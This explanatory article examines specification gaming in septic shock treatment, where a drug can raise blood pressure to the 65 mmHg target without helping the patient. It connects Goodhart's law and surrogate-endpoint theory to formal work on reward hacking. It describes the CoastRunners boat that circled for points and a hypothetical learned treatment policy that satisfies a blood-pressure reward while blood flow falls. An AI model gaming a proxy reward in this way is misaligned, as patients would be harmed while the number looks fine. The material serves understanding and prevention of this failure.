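# Specification gaming in clinical decision support: meeting a blood-pressure target without helping the patient

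## What a blood-pressure target stands for, and how it can be met without helping the patient

Hospitals use numbers to guide much of their treatment. A protocol may require nurses to keep a patient's blood pressure above a set level, and a computer program may recommend the drug doses that earned high scores during its training. Specification gaming means meeting a numerical goal without serving its purpose, so that the patient is no better off, or is worse off. The term comes from research on artificial intelligence (AI), but clinicians who have never heard it know the problem well. Septic shock is a good example to study because much of its treatment is aimed at one target, a mean arterial pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and a drug can raise that pressure directly.

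### Septic shock and how clinicians treat it

Sepsis is organ damage that arises from the body's response to an infection. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guideline, puts its toll at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. *Unveiling the research advances of sepsis* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 31.5 percent of survivors rely on nursing care after discharge. "Patient outcome" means whatever happens to the patient, including death or survival, lasting organ damage, disability and time in hospital.

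In septic shock the circulation fails as well. Blood vessels lose their tone and widen, pressure falls, and organs may no longer get enough blood. Antibiotics treat the infection, as does surgery or drainage where there is something to drain. The rest of the treatment keeps the patient alive in the meantime. It starts with fluids, usually a salt solution given into a vein. Prescott and colleagues suggest at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, about 2.1 litres for someone who weighs 70 kg. If the pressure stays low, clinicians add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's list of the recommendations, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), puts norepinephrine first and adds vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising.

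Clinicians track progress with several measurements, including lactate and the SOFA score. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, so a high level suggests poor circulation. But De Backer (2017), in *Detailing the cardiovascular profile in shock patients*, points out that sepsis can also raise lactate by speeding up the breakdown of sugar, even when oxygen is plentiful, and that a level still high after the first day often has some cause other than lack of oxygen. The SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score grades the lungs, clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each, for a total of 0 to 24, where higher is worse. Its circulation item counts vasopressor doses as well as low pressure, so a patient whose pressure looks fine only because of a large dose still scores badly.

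Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat. The heart spends more of each beat filling than ejecting, so the usual estimate is the lower (diastolic) reading plus a third of the difference between the upper and lower readings. A pressure of 90 over 51 gives a MAP of 64, just short of the target.

### Why pressure, and why 65

Blood pressure matters because it drives blood flow to the organs. *Personalizing blood pressure management in septic shock* (Kato and Pinsky, 2015) describes how an organ keeps its blood flow steady as pressure changes by widening or narrowing its small arteries, a process called autoregulation. Once pressure falls so low that these arteries are as wide as they can go, the organ can no longer compensate, and its blood flow falls linearly with pressure. Prescott and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 60 mmHg, so a target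 of 65 mmHg is slightly above it.

Clinicians would presumably steer by blood flow if it were as easy to measure as pressure. In *Early administration of norepinephrine increases cardiac preload and cardiac output*, Hamzaoui, Georger and colleagues (2010) needed a catheter in the groin artery and three injections of salt solution for each reading of cardiac output, the litres of blood the heart pumps each minute. Less invasive monitors exist, but SCCM lists the evidence for them in septic shock as insufficient for a recommendation. Pressure can be measured with a cuff, or with a thin tube in an artery that gives a new value with every heartbeat.

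The evidence for choosing 65 over, say, 60 or 75 was weaker than the target's fame suggests. De Backer traces the choice to observational data in which patients who stayed below 65 died more often and those who went higher did no better. Such data suffer from confounding, a distortion that arises when a factor such as how ill a patient is affects both treatment and outcome. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) discusses an example, a reanalysis of a Japanese trial in older patients. Patients who took at least 12 hours to reach their pressure target, or never reached it, had about one and a half times the odds of dying within 90 days compared with those who reached it in the first hour. But all 18 patients who never reached the target died, and without them the difference was no longer significant. Patients whose pressure nobody could raise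 were presumably the sickest to begin with, so missing the target may have reflected their illness more than it caused their deaths.

Randomised trials have since compared one target with another. Based on these trials, Prescott and colleagues recommend an initial target of 65 mmHg rather than a higher one, and suggest 60 to 65 mmHg for patients aged 65 or more. They also ask clinicians to keep the pressure within about 5 mmHg of the target. This range, new in 2026, adds an upper limit that "at least 65" lacks.

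### One reading, two circulations

A simple equation ties pressure to flow:

$$\text{MAP} \approx \text{cardiac output} \times \text{vascular resistance} + \text{central venous pressure}$$

Cardiac output is measured in litres per minute. Resistance, in mmHg per litre per minute, is how strongly the vessels oppose blood flow, and central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins that return blood to the heart. If a patient has an output of 5, a resistance of 10 and a venous pressure of 8, the MAP is 5 × 10 + 8 = 58 mmHg. Suppose a vasopressor then narrows the vessels and raises the resistance to 15, and the heart's output falls to 4 because it is pumping against that higher resistance. The MAP rises to 4 × 15 + 8 = 68 mmHg, which meets the target even though blood flow has fallen by a fifth.

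The same 68 can come about quite differently. Suppose the vessels stay as they were and output rises to 6, because fluid has filled the heart better:

| | Output | Resistance | Venous pressure | MAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before treatment | 5 | 10 | 8 | 58 |
| Vessels narrow, output falls | 4 | 15 | 8 | 68 |
| Vessels unchanged, output rises | 6 | 10 | 8 | 68 |

In practice, fluid would also raise the venous pressure slightly. The monitor shows the same pressure for both treated patients, although one has 50% more blood flow than the other. At a resistance of 15, cardiac output could fall to 3.8 litres a minute before the reading dropped to 65 mmHg.

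The patient in the middle row is not necessarily worse off, because a fifth less total flow need not mean a fifth less for each organ. Kato and Pinsky explain that the receptors through which norepinephrine narrows vessels are dense in skin and muscle, sparser in the gut, sparser still in the kidneys, few in the heart and absent in the brain's circulation. If a MAP of 58 had left the brain below its autoregulation threshold, raising it to 68 may well send more blood there while the skin and gut get less. Whether this helps the patient depends on which organs lost the missing litre, and the MAP does not show that. It also does not show the pressure that drives blood through a particular organ. For the kidney, that is the MAP minus either the venous pressure or the pressure inside the abdomen, whichever is higher. If the pressure in a swollen abdomen is 20 mmHg, a MAP of 65 leaves 45 mmHg to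 drive blood through the kidney.

Vasopressors often raise flow as well as pressure. In the 105 patients whom Hamzaoui and colleagues studied, norepinephrine raised MAP from 54 to 76 and cardiac index (output per square metre of body surface) from 3.2 to 3.6. The drug tightens veins as well as arteries, which pushes stored blood back to the heart, and it strengthens the heartbeat. Output did not change significantly in a subgroup of 17 patients with weak hearts whose pressure rose to 75 or above. Patients in this study got the drug early, after about a litre of fluid, and many of their hearts still had room to fill. In most earlier studies, generally of patients who had already had abundant fluid, output stayed about the same. In *Effects of changes in arterial pressure on organ perfusion during septic shock*, however, output rose from 6.1 to 6.7 litres a minute as clinicians raised MAP from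 65 to 85, and lactate fell slightly.

In *Left ventricular-arterial coupling as a predictor of stroke volume response to norepinephrine*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2021) saw both patterns in one unit. They measured 34 patients with ultrasound before and after norepinephrine. In 19 of them, the volume of blood per heartbeat rose by at least 15 percent, and cardiac index rose from 3.2 to 3.6. In the other 15, MAP rose from 59 to 73 while cardiac index went from 3.5 to 3.3, a change small enough to be due to chance. By the equation, those group averages imply that resistance rose by about a third. These 15 patients reached the target with no gain in total flow. The two groups had almost the same blood pressure beforehand, so it could not be used to predict which patients would respond this way. Three of the 15 died in hospital, compared with six of the 19, but these numbers are far too small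 to show whether either group fared better.

An outright fall in flow, as in the worked example, looks less common than no change. The nearest parallel comes from *Comparing the hemodynamic effect of a large arteriovenous fistula*, which used an experimental model without sepsis. Norepinephrine produced two distinct responses in that model. In one, resistance rose by around 66 percent and output fell by 8 percent, and in the other, resistance did not change and output rose by 20 percent. The worked example uses a drop of a fifth to make the illustration clear.

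De Backer notes that tissues can stay short of blood even after both pressure and cardiac output reach their targets, because sepsis disturbs the smallest vessels unevenly, leaving closed ones beside open ones. The signs can include mottled skin, little urine or lactate that does not clear, all of which *Norepinephrine in septic shock* lists as possible findings in patients already at their MAP target. A drug can also correct pressure and output without correcting the original problem. In the experiment behind *Fluid loading and norepinephrine infusion mask the left ventricular preload decrease*, fluid around the lungs had reduced the filling of the heart. Norepinephrine raised MAP from 57 to 74 and output from 1.8 to 2.5 litres a minute, but the fluid was still there. In septic shock the original problem is an infection, which norepinephrine does not treat.

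### Proxies, targets and rewards

Mean arterial pressure (MAP) is used here as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal that matters. The goal is a patient who survives with working organs, but that outcome comes days or months later and depends on much besides blood pressure. A target is a value of the proxy that clinicians, hospitals or machines are told to reach. Clinical trials also use proxies, called surrogate endpoints, which are laboratory or bedside measurements that substitute for a patient outcome. The general worry about proxies is known as Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

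AI researchers encountered the same problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores each of the program's steps or results, and training shifts the program towards whatever earns the highest total. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, and it learned to circle through the same three targets because this scored better than finishing the race. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described such cases in a 2020 essay on "specification gaming", which they defined as behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving the intended result. They compared it to a student copying homework answers instead of learning the material.

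A medical version would be a reward function that gives one point for every hour with a MAP of 65 or more. Both treated patients in the table would earn the same points, and a patient with an untreated infection would lose none until the pressure fell below 65. The arithmetic is correct, but the formula differs from what its designers want, which researchers call reward misspecification. Most designers add terms for drug doses, lactate or death, but each one requires another choice about what to count and how much weight to give it.

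Hospitals don't let a program experiment freely on patients in shock, so researchers use offline reinforcement learning, in which the program learns a policy (a rule that picks a treatment for each patient state) from records of past care. They then need off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate how well the policy would have worked if doctors had followed it. Confounding can bias both steps, because doctors gave the strongest treatment to the patients who were already most likely to die.

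### Who or what misses the goal

A clinician or a protocol can end up treating the number instead of the patient. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, interviewed 18 consultants at one intensive care unit in Edinburgh and checked the targets of 66 patients there. Sixteen of the consultants agreed that people with long-standing high blood pressure may need a higher target, and one consultant asked, "Why keep chasing a single number?" Yet of the 24 patients with that history, 17 had the standard target of 65 mmHg and only four had a higher one. Patients who received vasopressors averaged about 78 mmHg over the monitoring period, well above the target on most of their charts, which suggests that some of them got more of the drug than the target required. Only three of the 66 patients had sepsis as their main diagnosis, so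 the figures show how a unit handles a default target but are weak evidence about septic shock in particular.

A hospital that must report whether each patient got a list of treatments on time can raise its score by improving care, but it can also do so without helping patients, by improving its paperwork or by giving treatments that count toward the score to people who don't need them. The main example is SEP-1, the US Medicare measure of whether hospitals complete a set list of early sepsis treatments on time. Prescott and colleagues caution that their conditional recommendations, which include giving 30 mL per kilogram of fluid, are less likely to suit rigid performance measures.

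The most important difference from the bedside case is that a learning system maximises a formula, so only the formula and its inputs can affect the result. A doctor who sees that a patient with a MAP of 68 is grey and confused can change the treatment, but a program can't respond to those signs if its data don't include skin colour or mental state.

None of this requires bad intent. The nurse who turns up the norepinephrine at a MAP of 62 is following the chart, and the hospital's records department is answering the regulator's question. The program's behavior can be explained without assuming it has intentions.

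### Forms of decision support

Clinical decision support is any protocol, alert or program that tells clinicians what to consider or do for a particular patient. Its forms differ mostly in how much they leave to the clinician. A protocol is a written sequence of steps and targets, such as fluids first and then norepinephrine to a MAP of 65, and whoever carries it out can depart from it. An alert draws attention to a patient when a score crosses a threshold, but leaves the choice of treatment to the clinician. In some hospitals the alert also summons a team to the bedside, which is called a "code sepsis". A treatment recommender proposes a drug or dose for the patient at that moment, often using a learned policy. An automatic controller reads the pressure and adjusts the infusion pump itself while a clinician supervises, so a mistaken target affects the patient unless the clinician or a built-in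 limit intervenes.

Different kinds of evidence on these tools and targets support different conclusions. Randomised trials can show that a treatment changed the target measurement without helping patients, because random assignment largely removes confounding. Studies of performance measures cover far more patients but cannot easily separate better care from better recording or from changes already under way. Prescott and colleagues cite 50 observational studies that together link sepsis improvement programmes to about a third lower odds of death, but conclude only that the programmes may have small effects on mortality. A published reward function shows exactly what a system's designers chose to reward. Simulations can show that a system trained on that function exploits it, but only in simulated patients. Evaluation on past records uses data from real patients but requires assumptions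 about why their doctors treated them as they did. Tests in working hospitals come closest to showing whether patients benefit, though many of them measure whether staff acted sooner or blood pressure stayed in range, which are also proxies.

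## Why a number that predicts survival can fail as a target

Patients in septic shock whose MAP stays above 65 mmHg die less often than patients whose pressure stays below that level. Using 65 as a target assumes that raising a patient's pressure will also improve survival. Economists have studied how such assumptions fail in public policy, and AI researchers have studied how they fail when programs are trained. Medical statisticians found much the same problem in drug trials, mostly independently.

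### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was claiming that the relationship between two quantities weakens when people use one to control the other. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1996 reformulation by Keith Hoskin, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern made popular a year later. Taken literally, this wording is too broad for blood pressure, because a MAP of 40 is still an emergency on any ward after a target has been set.

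Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) stays close to that narrower claim and distinguishes four ways the relationship can fail to hold.

The simplest variant is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus noise, selecting high values of the proxy also selects for positive errors. Suppose true pressures on a ward average 62 mmHg with a standard deviation of 6, and the cuff's errors also have a standard deviation of 6. A patient whose cuff reads 68 has an expected true pressure of 65, because on average half of the excess over 62 is error. A nurse who repeats the measurement until it reaches 65 makes the bias worse. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless, since patients with high readings still tend to have higher true pressures than the rest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) rates it the easiest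 variant to correct, because Bayes' rule gives the amount by which to discount the reading.

In the extremal variant, the relationship holds only within the range where people observed it. Blood flow to an organ rises with pressure up to the autoregulation threshold, roughly 60 mmHg, then levels off. A straight line fitted to data from patients between 45 and 60 mmHg would therefore predict large gains in flow at 85 mmHg, most of which wouldn't occur.

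In the causal variant, the intervention itself causes the failure. Severe illness contributes to both low blood pressure and death, and norepinephrine raises the pressure without treating the infection. Manheim and Garrabrant call the pure case, in which changing the number has no effect on the outcome, metric manipulation, and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades. Norepinephrine isn't a pure case, because pressure drives blood through the organs. Antibiotics can improve both pressure and survival because they treat the infection that is making the patient ill.

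Adversarial effects require a second party with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant give the (possibly legendary) example of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Similarly, if an insurer paid hospitals according to the share of their septic shock patients who are at 65 mmHg six hours after diagnosis, a hospital could raise its share by diagnosing septic shock in milder cases, or by charting the best reading of each hour. The variants often occur together. The hospital might also raise norepinephrine doses, which would add a causal effect to the adversarial one.

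### When selecting harder stops helping

The four variants describe mechanisms but not the size of their effects. More mathematical studies define the proxy as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the error. They keep only the cases where $M$ exceeds a threshold $m$ and track the average of $G$ as $m$ rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often the error takes extreme values. If huge errors are more common than hugely good outcomes, a very high score is most likely the result of a huge error.

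El-Mhamdi and Hoang assumed that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop that assumption. When both quantities are normally distributed around zero, they find, for large $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\, m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the goal, $b$ the variance of the error and $c$ their covariance. With $a=4$, $b=1$ and $c=0$, each extra unit of proxy brings 0.8 units of goal. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising, so they call this case benign.

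Their result requires the goal to vary more than the error. Without that condition, the coefficient can be negative, which means that selecting for the proxy makes the goal worse. For example, $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$ give −0.25. This happens only when the error is large and negatively correlated with the goal. A drug would produce such an error if it raised pressure most in the patients whose blood flow it cut most. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with a heavy-tailed error in which the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

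These results concern a threshold that rises without limit, but clinicians don't raise a MAP target indefinitely. For a target of 65 mmHg, how the error relates to the goal probably matters more than the far tail.

### What a valid surrogate has to do

Drug trials use surrogate endpoints because deaths accumulate slowly, so a trial that counts them must be larger and longer. In the 1980s the usual definition of a surrogate required little more than a good correlation with the true endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a much stricter definition, under which a variable is a surrogate only if a test for a treatment difference on it is also a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint.

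To make this checkable, he set two main conditions. The surrogate must carry information about the true endpoint, and, once its history is known, the treatment must carry no further information. With death as the endpoint, the second condition reads

$$\lambda(t;\, S(t), x) = \lambda(t;\, S(t))$$

where $\lambda$ is the death rate at time $t$, $S(t)$ the surrogate's history up to then, and $x$ the treatment. Among patients with the same blood-pressure record, those on the drug must die at the same rate as those off it. Prentice also had to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate happen to cancel out exactly in their effect on deaths.

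The condition is demanding for MAP. A patient at 66 mmHg on a large dose of norepinephrine is usually in more danger than a patient at 66 on none, so the same reading goes with different death rates. Prentice's remedy for such cases was to put more into the surrogate, and a record of pressure together with vasopressor dose would come closer. (The SOFA score's circulation item does this in a crude way.)

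Prentice also insisted that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments under comparison. His example was blood pressure, which might stand in for coronary heart disease in a trial of blood-pressure drugs but would be unsuitable in a trial of cholesterol drugs. Similarly, in septic shock, evidence about norepinephrine doesn't automatically carry over to a new vasopressor. Prentice suggested testing the condition by modeling the death rate using both surrogate and treatment, to see whether treatment still matters once the surrogate is accounted for. This test requires the data on deaths that the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

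Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate end points in clinical trials*, describe four ways a surrogate can mislead, and septic shock has a plausible example of each. First, the surrogate may not be on the disease's causal path. Lactate can rise because sepsis speeds up the breakdown of sugar, and lowering it would then do nothing for the organs. Second, the disease may cause damage by several paths while the treatment affects only the one involving the surrogate, as when a vasopressor restores pressure but leaves the smallest vessels blocked. Third, the treatment may work by a path that the surrogate doesn't capture. An antibiotic can save a patient without much change in blood pressure in the first hours, so judging it by pressure would make a good drug look useless. Finally, the treatment may have effects outside the disease process, as when vasopressors reduce blood flow to the fingers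 or gut and disturb the heart's rhythm.

### The surrogate paradox in numbers

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make outcomes worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Suppose half the patients in a unit reach a MAP of 65, and 25% of them die, compared with 45% of the rest. Overall mortality is 35%. A new drug raises the share who reach the target from 50% to 80%. If the death rates in the two groups stay the same, mortality should fall to 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 45% = 29%.

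The drug might also harm patients directly, for example by damaging the heart or gut. If that harm adds 10 percentage points to every patient's risk of death, mortality is 39%, four points higher than with no drug.

| | Reach 65 | Deaths above the line | Deaths below the line | All deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drug | 50% | 25% | 45% | 35% |
| Drug, as the surrogate predicts | 80% | 25% | 45% | 29% |
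| Drug, if pressure is only a marker of illness | 80% | 32.5% | 45% | 35% |
| Drug, with 10 points of direct harm | 80% | 35% | 55% | 39% |

The drug moves 30% of patients across the blood-pressure target, and crossing it lowers mortality by 20 percentage points, so this effect reduces overall mortality by 6 points. If the drug's direct harm raises mortality by more than 6 points, it does more harm than good.

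In the bottom row, 35% of patients above the line die, compared with 55% of those below it. That 20-point gap is the same as before, so pressure predicts survival just as well, and anyone who checked only that correlation among treated patients would find nothing wrong. Checking Prentice's condition reveals the problem, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with the same pressure status.

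The third row shows a less obvious failure, in which the 20-point gap comes entirely from how ill the patients were. The drug moves 30 in every 100 patients over the line, but their risk stays at 45%. Deaths don't change, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. This is a small example of the collapse of a regularity that Goodhart described, and it can happen without a toxic drug.

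The paradox can arise even when raising pressure has a causal benefit on average and the drug acts only through pressure. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) starts from the observation that when two average effects in a chain are both positive, the overall effect need not be. Suppose 100 patients are all below a target of 65. Reaching it would cut the risk of death from 45% to 25% for 70 of them, but raise it from 30% to 40% for the other 30, who have weak hearts. Bringing everyone to 65 would prevent 11 deaths on average, but a drug that raises pressure only in the 30 would cause three extra deaths. Whether a target helps can therefore depend on which patients reach it. Population-wide checks can miss this problem. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which Prentice's criterion holds for a whole population while the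 paradox occurs among individuals.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the standard example, a cardiology drug that won approval because it suppressed abnormal heart rhythms, which were associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased cardiac deaths. In septic shock, the drug 546C88 raised blood pressure but also increased mortality.

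### Reward hacking as a formal property

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for a program that earns a high score on an imperfect reward function and does badly by the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ its total under the proxy. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

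$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A proxy is hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it cannot reduce the true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth one point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would prefer the two rooms. Roughly, a designer can leave things out of the proxy as long as together they matter less than any single thing left in. A blood-pressure reward is unlikely to pass that test, since it leaves out the infection, the kidneys and the brain.

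Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that includes some policy together with every slight variation on it. For such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same score. This follows because a policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with the rewards as weights. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and the set includes a policy with that change. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help, because that smaller set also includes some policy with all its slight variations.

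The results are more favourable when the set of policies is finite, such as three written protocols. Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy then exists for any true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found a gap in the theorem's statement and repaired it by excluding a degenerate case, in which the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. The theorem does not identify the safe proxy, so it does not show that MAP is safe.

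The same 2026 work extends the idea from rewards to models of the world. A program that learns from simulated patients can have a perfect reward function and still rank the worse of two policies higher, because the simulator is wrong about how patients respond. Even limiting the choice to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee that a useful but imperfect simulator will rank them correctly. Planning over a short enough horizon can limit the damage.

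Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict to be useful. It counts a proxy as hackable if the proxy and the true reward rank any pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training would never reach those policies or the difference between them is trivial. Later work uses comparisons closer to what a doctor would care about. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to two policies, the one that scores best on the proxy and a reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy. In their definition, as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, hacking occurs when the trained policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. If the reference policy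 is usual care, a randomised trial makes the same comparison. The 2026 method trains against the worst true reward that the assumed correlation allows, which guarantees a minimum improvement if the assumption is right.

### Where the two theories agree and differ

The worked example is a failure under both accounts. The drug policy scores 80% on the proxy, compared with 50% without the drug, but 61% of patients survive with the drug, compared with 65% without it, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Every surrogate paradox is a reversal of this kind. Under both theories, correlation is not sufficient evidence that a proxy is good, and whether it is good depends on the set of options being compared. This dependence appears in similar forms in Prentice's warning about cholesterol drugs and in the role of the policy set in Skalse and colleagues' theorems.

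Neither condition implies the other, though. Suppose the drug's direct harm were 3 points instead of 10. Mortality would be 32%, lower than 35%, and the proxy would have ranked the two policies correctly. Prentice's condition would still fail, because patients on the drug would die more often than others at the same pressure. Now suppose the risk of death depends on pressure alone, and is 45% at 55 mmHg, 25% at 70 and 50% at 95. One treatment holds every patient at 70. Another leaves half at 55 and drives half to 95, which gives a higher average, 75. Prentice's condition holds, but a reward for average pressure favours the second treatment, under which 47.5% of patients die, over the first, under which 25% die. His criterion concerns whether a treatment makes a difference, and he deliberately left aside the size of that difference.

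A trial usually compares two or three treatments that people chose for medical reasons, while a learning system searches a huge number of policies for whatever scores highest. The system is therefore more likely to find a policy that improves the surrogate but worsens survival, if one exists. A surrogate that has worked well in a dozen drug trials has not been tested under that kind of search.

### How hard, and by what means

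A general warning against proxies is largely unhelpful, because every goal needs some measurement. It is more useful to ask how hard a given proxy can be pushed. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, accepts that metrics are useful for measuring and motivating, and that they bring some distortion. Several theoretical results also support moderate use. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising a proxy typically improves results up to a threshold and worsens them after it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls "Goldilocks' law": if a proxy would lead a sufficiently capable optimiser to catastrophe, there is another proxy, built on no more information about the true goal, that improves on the present when the optimiser's abilities are limited enough.

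Suppose that raising blood pressure from 50 to 65 mmHg prevents four deaths per 100 patients for each 5 mmHg, and that raising it above 65 prevents none. Suppose also that the extra drug needed for each 5 mmHg causes one death per 100 patients throughout. Going from 50 to 65 then saves nine lives per 100 patients, and going from 65 to 80 loses three of them. A trial comparing 80 with no treatment would show a benefit, even though a trial comparing 80 with 65 would show harm. In this example, the guideline's advice to stay within about 5 mmHg of the target makes sense because it limits how far treatment raises blood pressure past the target.

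The outcome depends on how blood pressure is raised as well as how hard the target is pursued. In the paradox example, halving the use of the drug would halve its gain to 3 points and its harm to 5, but patients would still be worse off than without it, as they would be at any level of use. The remedy is a different way of raising pressure, or a different target. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly asks for a proxy to be validated under both the selection pressures and the interventions it will guide.

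Theory cannot establish how often, or how badly, proxies fail in practice. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The experiments on misspecified rewards that they cite found hacking in five of nine settings, but researchers had built those proxies by hand to study the problem, so the result does not estimate the rate in hospitals. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) estimates the probability that the surrogate paradox will occur in a new study, and *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) does so with weaker assumptions about how far results carry over between studies. Both methods need earlier studies that recorded the surrogate and the true outcome together. For a vasopressor, the unknowns are how much of the 20-point gap the pressure itself causes and how much direct harm the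 drug does. Randomised trials that count deaths are needed to find out whether the benefit outweighs the harm.

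## Randomised trials of treatments and protocols that improved the number

By the late 1990s, doctors were testing 546C88, a drug that seemed to act closer to the cause of low blood pressure in septic shock than norepinephrine does. During sepsis the body makes too much nitric oxide, a gas that widens blood vessels by relaxing the muscle in their walls. 546C88 resembles arginine, the amino acid from which the body makes nitric oxide, and blocks production by taking arginine's place on the enzymes that make the gas.

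### 546C88

Víteček, Lojek and colleagues (2012), in *Arginine-Based Inhibitors of Nitric Oxide Synthase*, review the drug's use in patients. In early studies it narrowed vessels and raised blood pressure, but cardiac output fell. In 32 patients with septic shock, doctors could reduce or stop norepinephrine and still keep MAP above 70 mmHg. A trial with 312 patients confirmed this. Its main measure was whether shock had resolved after 72 hours, which is itself a proxy. Survival was about the same with and without the drug. Cardiac output stayed lower with the drug than with placebo, much as in the worked example of narrowed vessels.

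The next trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (López et al., 2004), measured deaths among 797 patients in 124 intensive care units. Doctors gave 546C88 or a placebo for up to 14 days, adjusting the dose to keep MAP between 70 and 90 mmHg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. Within 28 days, 259 of 439 patients on 546C88 had died (59%), compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). The trial stopped early after its safety board reviewed the data. More of the patients on 546C88 died of cardiovascular causes, and fewer died of multiple organ failure. Heart failure, low cardiac output and high pressure in the lung arteries were also more common among patients given the drug.

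Doctors aimed for at least 70 mmHg in the placebo group too, using ordinary vasopressors. Dünser, Ruokonen and colleagues (2009), in *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality*, analysed that group and found that 290 of the 358 patients averaged 70 mmHg or more during shock. So the trial compared two ways of keeping blood pressure up. It is strong evidence against using 546C88 as López and colleagues did, but it can't show that the target was wrong, because both groups had the same target.

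The most likely explanation for the deaths is that nitric oxide has benefits as well as harms. It keeps platelets from clumping, stops white blood cells from sticking to vessel walls and helps regulate the heartbeat, and 546C88 blocks all three forms of the enzyme that makes it. *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that vessels narrowed too much. *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline in the Setting of Septic Shock* describes experiments in sheep where a similarly unselective blocker restored blood pressure but not kidney function. In a trial of 398 patients whose shock came from a heart attack, 546C88 again raised blood pressure without helping them. On the drug 48% died, compared with 42% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance.

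The investigators blamed the dose. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* (Talisa, Yende and colleagues, 2018) reports that patients with relatively low exposure to 546C88 had a significant survival benefit, which suggested that exposure overall had been too high. This may be right, but those exposures were not randomised. Doctors started at 2.5 mg per kilogram per hour and could go up to eight times that rate to reach the blood-pressure target, so patients who stayed on low doses were probably the ones whose pressure was easiest to raise. If the dose explanation is correct, the target may be partly to blame after all, since adjusting a drug to a target gives the most drug to the patients who respond least. *Bench to bedside review* still lists both the dose and the management of blood pressure among the questions about the trial.

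Dünser and colleagues found a similar pattern with ordinary vasopressors. Among placebo patients whose pressure averaged 70 mmHg or more, higher pressure was not associated with survival, but higher vasopressor doses were associated with more deaths. The researchers adjusted for severity of illness, but a severity score probably misses some of the reasons a patient needs more norepinephrine.

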